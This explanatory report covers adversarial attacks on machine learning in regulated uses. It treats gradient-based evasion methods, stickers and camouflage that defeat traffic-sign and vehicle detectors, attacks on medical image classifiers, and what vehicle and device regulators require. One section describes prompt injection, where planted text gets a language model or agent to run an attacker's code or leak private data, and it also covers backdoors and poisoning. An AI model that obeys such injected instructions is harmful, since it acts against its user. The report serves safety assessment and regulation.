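# Adversarial attacks on machine learning models in regulated uses

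## How models are attacked and what regulators ask of them

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail. The attacker either crafts inputs that mislead a trained model or corrupts the data a model learns from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the subject to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. Research grew quickly after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make image-recognition networks give almost any answer. Between 2021 and mid-2024, researchers posted more than 11,000 papers on the subject.

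Machine learning models now read road signs for driver-assistance systems, check medical scans for disease, compare faces with passport photographs and score credit applicants. In each field, laws or regulators call for evidence about how a product behaves. It is much less settled what that evidence should cover when someone is trying to make the product fail.

### From input to output, and back

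A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. For an image, the numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions. It repeats this over many layers until it has one score for each possible label, then returns the label with the highest score.

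Training sets a model's weights, starting from arbitrary values and using a large set of examples with known labels. A loss function L measures how wrong the model's scores are on an example. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

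An attacker can use the gradient calculation that trains a model to find changes to an image that will mislead it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the model more wrong. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the training objective rewards correct answers on the training examples but doesn't specify that the model should resist an adversary.

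### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. To make "slightly" exact, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first fix the set of changes that the attacker may make and then treat the attack as a search within that set. Take an input x with true label y, a model with weights θ, and a limit ε. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves:

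maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds if the model gives x + δ a wrong label. The attacker uses the loss as a stand-in for this goal because a label changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", had posed the problem the other way round, choosing a wrong label and then looking for the smallest change that produces it.

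Both versions assume that the change does not alter the true answer. If someone redraws a 3 until it is an 8, a model that outputs "8" is correct.

The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a measure of size, and the choice of measure determines which changes the attacker can make. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or straight-line distance. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.01, the attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.01. Under an L2 limit of 1, they may make small changes across the whole image or turn one pixel from black to white, which uses the whole limit.

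Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change in both norms, though hardly anyone would see it. A sticker on a real object is also a large change, but a passer-by may see it and think nothing of it. Mądry and colleagues worked with L-infinity limits and called fuller measures of perceptual similarity an important direction for later research. A claim that a model is "robust" therefore means little without a stated norm and limit.

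### A worked example

The simplest classifier computes a single score, s = w·x, by multiplying each pixel's value by its weight and adding the results. A positive score means one label and a negative score the other. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the image's score is −0.5.

The attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. (This assumes that no pixel is already at the end of its range.) Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score. Over 10,000 pixels that comes to 1.0, so the score goes from −0.5 to +0.5 and the label flips. On a display with 256 levels of grey, no pixel has changed by more than three levels.

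Goodfellow and colleagues give ε × m × n as the general formula for the change in the score, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect on the score grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With 100 pixels and the same weights, the attacker would have moved the score by only 0.01. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change per pixel that exactly reverses a linear score as twice the size of the score, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 2 × 0.5 / 100, or 0.01.

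Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, their effects on the score mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth of the shift an attacker achieves. This is why a model can pass tests with blurred or grainy pictures and still be easy to attack.

Real data behave the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of them wrong. After they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, it got 99% wrong. This change is much larger than the one in the example above, because these images have only 784 pixels, but people can still read the digits. Szegedy and colleagues directly compared adversarial changes with noise. The model still classified 51% of the digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but it classified none correctly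 after adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large.

### One step or many

A deep network has no single list of weights that tells the attacker which way to push each pixel, but the gradient supplies a local substitute. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full allowance in the harmful direction:

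x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

For the linear score above, this is exactly the attack already described. On a deep network it is an approximation, but it takes little compute because it needs only one pass of backpropagation. It made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. The attacker moves by a smaller amount α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, moves again, and after each move pulls the image back inside the limit:

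x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Π is the projection back onto the allowed set. With an L-infinity limit, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value.

Repetition helps because deep networks are not very linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. Five years later, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on actual networks and reported significant nonlinear behaviour even within small changes to an input, with more of it in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The worked example is therefore exact for linear models but only a rough guide to deep ones. FGSM still fools deep networks, whether or not the original explanation is right.

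To test how well PGD searches for adversarial examples, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each image they tested. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist. They also used PGD for adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated during training.

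An assessor can treat a successful PGD attack as proof that a model is vulnerable. If the attack fails, that is decent evidence that the model resists similar attacks within the same limit, but it does not establish certified robustness, which is a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated limit alters the output.

### Who attacks, when, and with what knowledge

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The most widely used vocabulary for threat models comes from a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by stage (training or use) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It is voluntary guidance and sets no legal standard.

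Attackers' goals follow the usual divisions of computer security. Attackers may want to make a system useless to others (availability), make it produce wrong outputs that suit them (integrity), or extract information from it (privacy). For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which attackers get around the developer's restrictions on the model.

| Attack | Stage | What the attacker must control | Usual result |
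|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Inputs to the finished model | A wrong output on those inputs |
| Data poisoning | Training | Part of the training data | Poor performance overall, or errors on chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | Training and use | Training data, code or the model itself, and later its inputs | A wrong output whenever a trigger appears |
| Prompt injection | Use | Text that a language model reads | The model follows the attacker's instructions |
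| Confidentiality attack | Mostly use | Queries to the model | Disclosure of training data or of the model's design |

Evasion attacks use adversarial examples, which can be generated with methods such as FGSM and PGD. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training data to change how the trained model behaves. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on messages labeled as spam but full of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Vassilev and colleagues note that such damage tends to show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Poisoning that targets only a few inputs is much harder to detect.

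A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. An assessor who tests the model only on images without the trigger may see normal results.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. An attacker who can place instructions in that material, for example on a web page or in a document, may get the model to act for them instead of its user. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that an attacker has typed into a form.

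Confidentiality attacks, which the taxonomy classifies under "privacy", try to extract secrets, for example by finding out whether a certain patient's record was in the training data or by copying the model. They matter for data protection and trade secrets, but they do not make a product give wrong answers, and none of the cases in the following sections depends on them.

The last part of a threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

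An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which is built on a substitute model and then used on the real target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on six small models that recognize handwritten digits and found that, depending on the pair, between 2% and 87% of the examples made for one model also fooled another. Keeping a model secret therefore gives some protection, but nobody can know in advance how much.

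The case for white-box testing, even when a manufacturer keeps its model on a locked server, is that weights leak, attackers learn, and a defence that depends on their ignorance may fail all at once. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must overcome, are important for the same reason. However, laboratory attacks can be more sophisticated than those criminals use. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. A regulator who tested only against PGD could miss attacks of this kind.

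### Agents and the 2026 draft

The March 2025 taxonomy devotes one short section to agents and describes security research on them as in its early stages. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a language model, carries out the actions the model selects, such as opening a web page or running code, and feeds the results into the next prompt. A prompt injection that would only spoil a chatbot's answer can make an agent run the attacker's code or send out private data.

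NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, and it adds an index of agent attacks beside the general one. It also uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what the 2025 edition called AI. The text may still change, so the 2025 edition remains the one to cite for settled definitions.

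*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) suggests what such an index has to cover. It groups attacks on agents into prompt injection, poisoning of the knowledge bases that agents consult, exploits of their tools, and threats that emerge only when several agents interact. Mitigation often means limiting the damage an attack can do. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions organisations that apply the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires.

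### What regulators ask for

Regulators judged products long before machine learning, and five of their terms recur below. Premarket review is a regulator's examination of the evidence about a product before its maker may sell it, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for many medical devices. Type approval is an authority's certificate that a representative unit, such as one car of a new model, meets the rules. The certificate covers every unit the maker builds to the same design. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an independent body shows that a product meets legal requirements before sale or use. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once the European Commission has cited it in the Official Journal,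 products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The last two terms matter most for the EU's AI Act, whose Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks.

Most of the evidence reviewed under these procedures shows how often a model fails on average. A tester draws cases that resemble normal use, counts the errors and reports a rate. This method is sound for failures caused by wear, weather or chance, because a fault that occurs once in a million cases will do harm about that often.

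An attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail and can then reuse it. A regulator therefore cannot use the rarity of such inputs in normal use to predict how often they will occur under attack. One network trained by Szegedy and colleagues misread only 1.64% of digits it had not seen before and none of its training images. Adversarial changes averaging about 6% of the brightness range made it misread every training image.

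Type approval assumes that one specimen represents all the others. This is truer of software than of most products, because every copy of a model has the same weights, but the shared weights also mean that an input that defeats one copy will probably defeat the rest.

A regulator cannot simply demand both high accuracy and high resistance to attacks. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse against attacks, while those optimised for resistance may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a medical device, this loss could mean more missed diagnoses among patients whom nobody is attacking. How much accuracy to give up depends on how likely an attack is, and testing the model cannot determine that likelihood.

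In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The main check in premarket review, type approval and conformity assessment comes before the product goes into use. A regulator who accepts NIST's conclusion would have to treat that check as provisional, and decide who must keep looking for new attacks after the sale and what happens to the approval when someone finds one.

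## Altered traffic signs and driver-assistance systems

An attacker at the roadside can alter a physical object but cannot edit the pixel values that a car's vision model receives. The car's camera photographs the object from a changing distance and angle, in whatever light there is. A change of three grey levels would be lost in printing or hidden by the camera's noise. In 2017 some researchers concluded that physical attacks on moving cars were not a practical threat.

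### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, got around these obstacles by making the changes large and disguising them as graffiti. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for a single pattern δ that works in many photographs of the same sign:

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), y* )

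Here f is the classifier, x_i is one photograph of the sign, and y* is the label the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45". The loss J is small when the classifier outputs that label. T_i turns and scales the pattern to match the sign in photograph i. The photographs show the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and the researchers added digitally cropped, brightened or distorted copies. The attacker minimises the average loss, and a pattern that works from only one spot has a high average loss.

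The other terms keep the pattern practical. The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the attack does not rely on the background. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. To decide where to put the stickers, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with a penalty that favours a few concentrated changes. This showed where the classifier was weakest, and they then repeated the search using the mask to limit changes to those areas.

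Researchers tested stickers on two classifiers they had built, one for US signs (91% accurate) and one trained mainly on German signs (95.7%). They photographed a real stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. Black and white stickers made the first classifier output "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. Stickers shaped like graffiti lettering worked from 10, and the five positions where they failed were all within 10 feet of the sign, where a moving car would have little room to react to a correct reading. The second classifier output "Speed Limit 80" from 12 positions.

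For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame, and all the classifications were correct in both videos of a clean sign. With stickers on the sign, the first classifier output the attacker's label in 84.8% of frames and the second in 87.5%. With a printed poster covering the whole sign, the first classifier did so in 100% of frames.

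Eykholt and colleagues obtained these results with white-box access to the classifiers, and they cropped every frame by hand so that the sign filled the picture. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, one classifier output the attacker's label 70% of the time and the other 60%. A car needs an object detector to find the sign in the scene before classifying it. The study did not attack detectors, and no car acted on the wrong labels.

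Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested altered speed-limit signs on a production car. They could not see inside its sign reader, so they used a transfer attack, generating about 1,500 signs against their own classifiers. They showed the signs on a television screen, photographed them from various positions, and kept about 100 that misled a different classifier more than 90% of the time. They chose a final set from these by eye, printed it at full size and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these did so on almost every lap.

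That 40% applies to signs that had survived two rounds of selection. It includes signs that made the system freeze for about a minute but excludes signs that produced no reaction. The researchers counted those as failed attacks, although an attacker who wanted the car to miss a speed limit would have counted them as successes.

### Four commercial cars

Testing one car of one model gives a regulator little evidence. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025, reports tests on four models. The four came from a list of five, all from model years 2023 or 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to say which model they left out or which car gave which result.

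Wang and colleagues concentrated on hiding attacks, which aim to stop a car from detecting a real sign. They chose three published methods whose attacks, when built against one research model, had also worked on others in physical tests. These were a version of RP2 for object detectors and two later methods, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods. Their versions roughly matched or beat the published success rates.

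Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, with one car recognising both, which gave five sign-reading functions to attack. The researchers tested each function against three attack methods, each optimised separately on two substitute detectors, for a total of 30 combinations. They put the signs on the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons and drove towards each from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, three times per combination. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver at the point where the driver would need it.

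The car displayed the sign on every run in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it on every run in the other two. The attacks' success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the transfer tests of the three original papers. FTE failed against all five functions, although it had the best published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its designers had also reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

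Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car. One was RP2, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three, at 18.9%, so the published rates did not predict which attack would work on which car. The low average success rate should also not reassure owners of that model much, because an attacker can rent the cars on sale, as the researchers did, and find out which one is vulnerable.

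Three runs per combination are not many. An attack that worked half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight, so a few of the 28 combinations with no successes may involve attacks that sometimes work. Wang and colleagues reply that each run already contains many detection attempts and that the outcome never varied between runs. That is a fair point, but those attempts all took place in nearly the same light and at the same speed. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This looks too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four.

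### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues think part of the gap between research models and cars comes from a design they call spatial memorization. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars tested still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most. These three cars stored the sign's type and position and cleared the record only after passing that position.

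With such a memory, a car needs to detect a sign only once. Suppose it has m separate chances to do so on its approach, and the attack succeeds at each chance with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

success at hiding a real sign = p^m

success at faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)^m

If a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, of hiding it every time. An attack that makes the car detect a false sign only 10% of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, of working at least once. For a 50% probability of overall success, the hiding attack needs a success rate of 96.6% per chance, while the false-sign attack needs 3.4%.

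Independence is a strong assumption because neighbouring frames look alike, so an attack that works in one tends to work in the next. If all 20 outcomes were always the same, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the false sign 10%, the same as without memory. Real approaches to a sign fall somewhere between independent and identical outcomes. This similarity between frames may explain why two attacks succeeded on every run against a car that did have the memory.

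Wang and colleagues built a fuller version of this calculation. They divide the approach into distance ranges, measure the success rate in each, and work out the number of chances from the car's speed and the time it needs to store a detection. Then they applied it to research models, at speeds of 25 to 35 mph:

| Hiding attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars | White-box success per frame, research models | Calculated success over the whole approach |
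|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The RP2 row shows how an average over frames can mislead. The attack hid the sign in nearly every frame taken from 20 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away, so a car would almost certainly detect the sign before passing it.

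RP2's 6.6% success rate comes from a measure under which an attack fails if the car detects the sign at any moment before passing it, however late. A car travelling at 30 mph that first detects a stop sign 20 metres away will reach it in 1.5 seconds, so it can stop only by braking hard at once. RP2's success rate would be far higher if the test were whether the car could still stop comfortably.

The rooftop tests were also run at low speed, so they may understate how well hiding attacks would work in traffic. If a car needs one second to store a detection, the formula gives it about 22 chances to detect a sign over 50 metres at 5 mph, but fewer than four at 30 mph. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance would succeed overall about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

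It is also unclear how much of the gap the memory explains. The one car without the memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car that any attack defeated had the memory. Wang and colleagues call the memory "one potential major factor". Another obvious candidate is that the cars' detectors differ from the substitutes the researchers used to optimise the patterns.

They did not test false signs on the cars, but they calculated that on research models, SIB's false-sign attack would succeed 64.2% of the time after transfer, against 12.4% for its hiding attack. If production cars behave the same way, the design that protects drivers from a hidden stop sign makes a fake one worse, because the car retains the false detection until it has driven past. For altered signs that a car misreads, like those of Morgulis and colleagues, the result depends on whether the car lets a later reading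 replace an earlier one, which nobody outside the manufacturers seems to know.

### When other parts of the car overrule the model

A sign memory is only one of the things that can change how a model's output affects a car's movement. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) studied others in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They attacked three driving agents (TCP, NEAT and Rails), programs that turn sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. Research teams had entered the agents in a public competition, and Wong and colleagues left the agents' code unchanged for the main tests. The simulated attacker knew the weights of the agent's vision model but nothing else about the agent, and could place one printed patch in the scene.

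The patches meant to stop the vehicle worked against all three agents. Against TCP, a patch of random noise had no effect, and neither did one optimised without correcting for how the simulator renders colour and light.

Other patches were meant to steer the vehicle out of its lane or make it miss a turn. They misled the model, but the car stayed on course. TCP and NEAT both predict waypoints, a short series of positions for the car to pass through, and use them to calculate a target angle. A rule compares this angle with the direction of the next GPS point on the planned route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the GPS point instead. A PID controller, a standard feedback formula, then converts the target into steering commands. The patches shifted the angle, but the steering commands stayed close to those of an ordinary drive.

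To find out which part was responsible, the researchers switched off the rules. TCP then left its lane, but NEAT still did not, probably because of its controller. When the researchers bypassed the model and fed each agent a fixed wrong steering angle, the vehicles still left their lanes only when the rules were off. By the researchers' count, the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

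The difference between the two goals arises because a GPS route gives an agent independent evidence of where the road goes, but not of whether a child or a stopped lorry is in the way. The agent can therefore use the route to reject a wrong turn, but not to reject a false command to brake. An unnecessary stop on a fast road can cause a collision from behind.

The tests favored the defense in that the attacker did not know about the rules and could not interfere with GPS. An attacker who knew the rules might pick a place where a dangerous direction stays within a rule's tolerance. But the researchers also helped the attacker by turning off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, because these effects made the search too difficult.

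Physical tests on simpler vehicles suggest what happens without such checks. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of small research cars with one camera and a basic controller, and the steering deviated strongly. They also cite an earlier experiment with a full driving system, in which attacks that succeeded more than 70% of the time at the component level had no effect on the vehicle. A false lane line is much easier to make than an optimised patch because it requires a projector but no knowledge of the model.

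### More cameras, more sensors

Carmakers can go further than rules by combining several kinds of sensor, an approach called sensor fusion. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and radar does so with radio waves, so a printed pattern that misleads a camera should not affect either. In *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025. Sixteen of the studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without any evidence that it would stop the attack in question, and only six attacked the fusion stage itself.

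Khan and colleagues describe an attack in which a single object interferes with camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Another attack places false lidar points where they match the camera image, so a consistency check doesn't detect them. In a digital simulation, Khan and colleagues combined infrared and lidar spoofing to create phantom obstacles. Attacks like these take more skill and equipment than putting a sticker on a sign. Sensor fusion makes attacks harder, but a manufacturer would have to measure how much harder for its own system.

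Adding cameras is a weaker measure, because the extra cameras can be exposed to the same deceptive pattern. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to hide a whole car from models that merge images from six cameras into one overhead map of the surroundings. They ran the model on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one contained the target car, then searched for a paint pattern that made the two internal maps as similar as possible around the car's position. The car takes up only about 3% of the map, and the attack had almost no effect when the researchers compared whole maps instead.

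Researchers printed a camouflage pattern meant to hide cars from detection models, stuck it on a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera rig. Three models that the researchers had not used to design the pattern missed the car in an average of 51.18% of the cases where those models had detected it in normal paint. The best earlier camouflage reached about 36% on the same three models.

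These detection failures occurred in photographs taken by a stationary rig, without a self-driving vehicle, lidar or radar. By the arithmetic above, a car missed in half the frames should soon be detected in another. But the failures may cluster at certain angles and distances. A sign memory does not help here because it relies on signs staying in place. A car in the next lane moves, and a tracker that stops detecting it will drop it within seconds.

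Lyu and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which they trained the models further on 500 images of the camouflaged car. The attack had cut one model's detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.618 to 0.191, and the extra training raised it to 0.615. Other models recovered less; one fell from 0.721 to 0.285 and returned only to 0.479. The training and test images showed the same camouflage, so the experiment did not measure how well the models would detect a car with a new pattern. Part of the gain may have come from training on more simulated images rather than from resistance to the attack, since one model scored higher on the camouflaged car after the extra training (0.614) than on the normal car before it (0.509).

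### What the UN vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cyber security is already in force. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) gives the text up to its third supplement. A manufacturer needs approval for both the vehicle type and the system it uses to manage cyber risks. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's type-approval authority, the regulation covers passenger cars, goods vehicles and many trailers, and corresponds closely to ISO 21434, the industry's standard for vehicle cyber security.

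A sticker on a stop sign is hard to classify under this scheme because the attacker does not connect to the car or change its software, and the sign belongs to a highway authority. One manufacturer might list such attacks among its cyber risks, while another might treat them as a question of camera performance and deal with them elsewhere, or not at all.

The rules for automated driving are newer. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185. Both apply to systems that perform the entire driving task, not to the driver-assistance functions that Wang and colleagues tested. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists manufacturers' main duties, which are to run an audited safety management system, show that their test tools are credible, record safety-relevant data in the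 vehicle and monitor its performance after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global regulation on a site that tracks vehicle rules, adds that manufacturers must write a safety case and support it with virtual, track and road tests.

Regulation 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) records that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July and gives countries six months to object.

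The GlobalAutoRegs summaries of the global regulation and its draft guidance do not mention deliberate attacks on perception, nor does the working group's list of future topics. An assessor would want to check the full texts, since the summaries may have left such attacks out. The guidance divides driving into nominal, critical and failure situations, and these attacks are hard to place among them because traffic may be normal and every sensor may be working as intended when a car passes an altered sign.

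In spring 2026, two proposals were made for the guidance. SAE, an engineering standards body, suggested that a performance problem found after sale should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. But an attack may have a frequency of zero until someone publishes a printable pattern, and then become common within days. The European Commission suggested letting assessors base their own confirmatory tests on the claims in a manufacturer's safety case, and test outside the conditions for which the system was designed. An assessor could then put an altered sign on a test track.

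UN News reports that an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. A competent driver stops at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a system that drives through one falls short of the standard, whether or not the rules mention attacks.

Manufacturers can also use ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on AI and safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by errors or inadequate outputs in AI components. An altered sign produces such an output, but attacks normally fall under ISO 21434. A manufacturer that assigns the two standards to separate teams needs to decide which team is responsible for altered signs.

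### Which results belong in a safety case

A safety case concerns what a vehicle does, so it should rely mainly on system-level tests, which cover the whole product. Model-level figures can greatly overstate or understate how often an attack succeeds against the vehicle. On the calculations above, a hiding attack that works in 57% of frames may succeed on 7% of approaches, while a false sign that works at one moment in ten may succeed on most approaches. No general discount converts model-level figures into system-level ones, because the conversion depends on the attacker's goal and on the car's other systems.

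One weakness of system-level tests is that testers may be unable to explain why a car passes. The car without a sign memory resisted every attack, and Wang and colleagues could not determine why. If the manufacturer replaces its detector in a software update, nobody outside the company can tell whether the car will still resist the attacks. A few runs at 5 mph in good light also cover only a small part of the conditions in which an attacker might act.

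A better safety case would cover each of the attacker's possible goals: hiding a sign, faking one, changing its meaning, stopping the car or steering it. For each goal, it would name the component meant to prevent harm when the model is wrong. The manufacturer could then test that component directly, as Wong and colleagues did when they fed their agents a fixed wrong angle. This test needs no adversarial example, so it does not go out of date when a stronger attack appears. It should also check whether the component acts soon enough to stop the vehicle or keep it in its lane, since a warning two car lengths before a junction is of little use.

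For some attack goals, the vehicle will have no component that can overrule the model. None of the three simulated agents could overrule a false command to stop, and a sign memory makes the effect of a fake sign last longer. In those cases the vehicle's safety depends on its model, so the safety case has to include tests of the model itself against the strongest attacks available.

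## Manipulated medical images and device approval

In medicine, a doctor can usually overrule a model. In April 2018, however, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its approval of the first image-reading system that could make a diagnosis without a doctor. Attacks are also easier in a clinic than at the roadside, because medical images are already files and whoever handles them can change pixel values directly. Staff take the images from standard positions with standard exposures, so an attack doesn't have to work from many distances and angles.

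### Three classifiers from 2018

The same month, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked three classifiers they had modelled on well-known published systems. The first used photographs of the retina to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye's blood vessels, at a stage that requires referral to a specialist. The second detected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the third detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. The researchers started each from ResNet-50, a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on public medical images.

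The researchers made invisible changes to the images using 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), altering each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five of 256 grey levels. They also made visible patches, optimised to mislead the classifier wherever they were placed on any image. For the black-box tests, they developed each attack on an independently trained copy of the same architecture, then used it against the target model. As a control, they added patches made from the ordinary medical images that the model had classified most confidently.

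| Accuracy on | Retinopathy | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary image patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

In white-box attacks, where the attacker has full access to the model, projected gradient descent (PGD) made the models misclassify every image, with an average confidence of 100%. Ordinary patches served as a control for the patch attacks, because any patch hides part of the image. They reduced accuracy somewhat, but only patches optimised to fool the models brought it close to zero.

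The transfer tests favored the attacker, whose substitute model had the same architecture as the target. Finlayson and colleagues defend this by arguing that most published medical systems start from one of a few pretrained networks, so an attacker's guess at the architecture will often be right.

### Tests of newer models

Those classifiers are now old technology. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers adapt to many tasks. Some are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text.

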